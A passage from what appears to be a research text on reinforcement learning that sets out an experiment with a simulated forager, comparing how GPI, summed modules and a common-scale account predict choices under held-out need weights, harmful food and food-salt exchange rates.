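The three views make different predictions, which can be tested with small changes to the forager's map. Let m be the amount of food in the melons, and also the amount of water; both were 0.7 before. An experimenter trains a separate agent for each of several values of m between 0.4 and 1. During training, each agent is either hungry or thirsty, never both at once, and explores enough to learn what every place contains. The experimenter then starts each agent at S, equally hungry and thirsty, and records whether it enters the middle corridor.

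From S, the berries and the pool are each worth 0.45 and the melons 0.9m, so the best plan switches to the melons at m = 0.5. GPI with the two seekers switches only when m exceeds 0.81, because until then both seekers turn back from M and the middle corridor scores only 0.3645. Summed modules switch at about m = 0.905 and never eat below that. The switching point therefore shows how far an agent can depart from what it has practised.

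The experiment has three more conditions. In the first, the agent has eaten so much that more food would harm it, so the weight on food is lower than it ever was in training. The other two add a third good, salt. In the second, the experimenter measures how much water the agent will give up for a unit of food, and how much salt for a unit of water. If the agent treats 1 unit of food as worth 2 of water and 1 of water as worth 3 of salt, and it values all three on a common scale, it should treat 1 unit of food as worth 6 of salt, even though it has never had to compare food with salt. In the third, the experimenter doubles the weight on water inside the agent, or makes the closest available change to its network.

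| Held-out condition | If the demand is met | If the agent only interpolates | If a common scale is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal needs, m between 0.5 and 0.81 | It takes the melons from S | It goes to the berries or the pool | Either result is acceptable |
| Food becomes harmful | It avoids food at once | Its errors grow as the weight leaves the trained range | All choices that involve food shift together |
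| Food against salt | It chooses well at the first attempt | It chooses well only near practised comparisons | The rate is 6, as the other two rates imply |
| Weight on water doubled | No particular prediction | No particular prediction | Water doubles in value against both other goods, and the rate between food and salt stays the same |

Borsa and colleagues' universal network had trained on policies for weights that its agent had never pursued, including mixtures like those in the test. If weights between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 are to be held out, a network of that kind must not train on any of them, even if the agent never pursues them during training. The experimenter should also run every condition twice, once announcing the weights and once leaving the agent to rely on its own stocks of food, water and salt. If the agent does well only when the weights are announced, the experimenter has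 been adjusting the trade-offs for it.

For a forager with exact scores, we can work out the results on paper. The experiment is more useful for agents whose results we can't work out from their networks, such as universal networks and trained keyboards, and we could run a version of the first three conditions with rats or people. An agent that takes the melons at m = 0.55 but has inconsistent exchange rates has handled a new circumstance without a common scale. By contrast, the forager with two seekers would have perfectly consistent rates but would walk past the melons until m reached 0.81.
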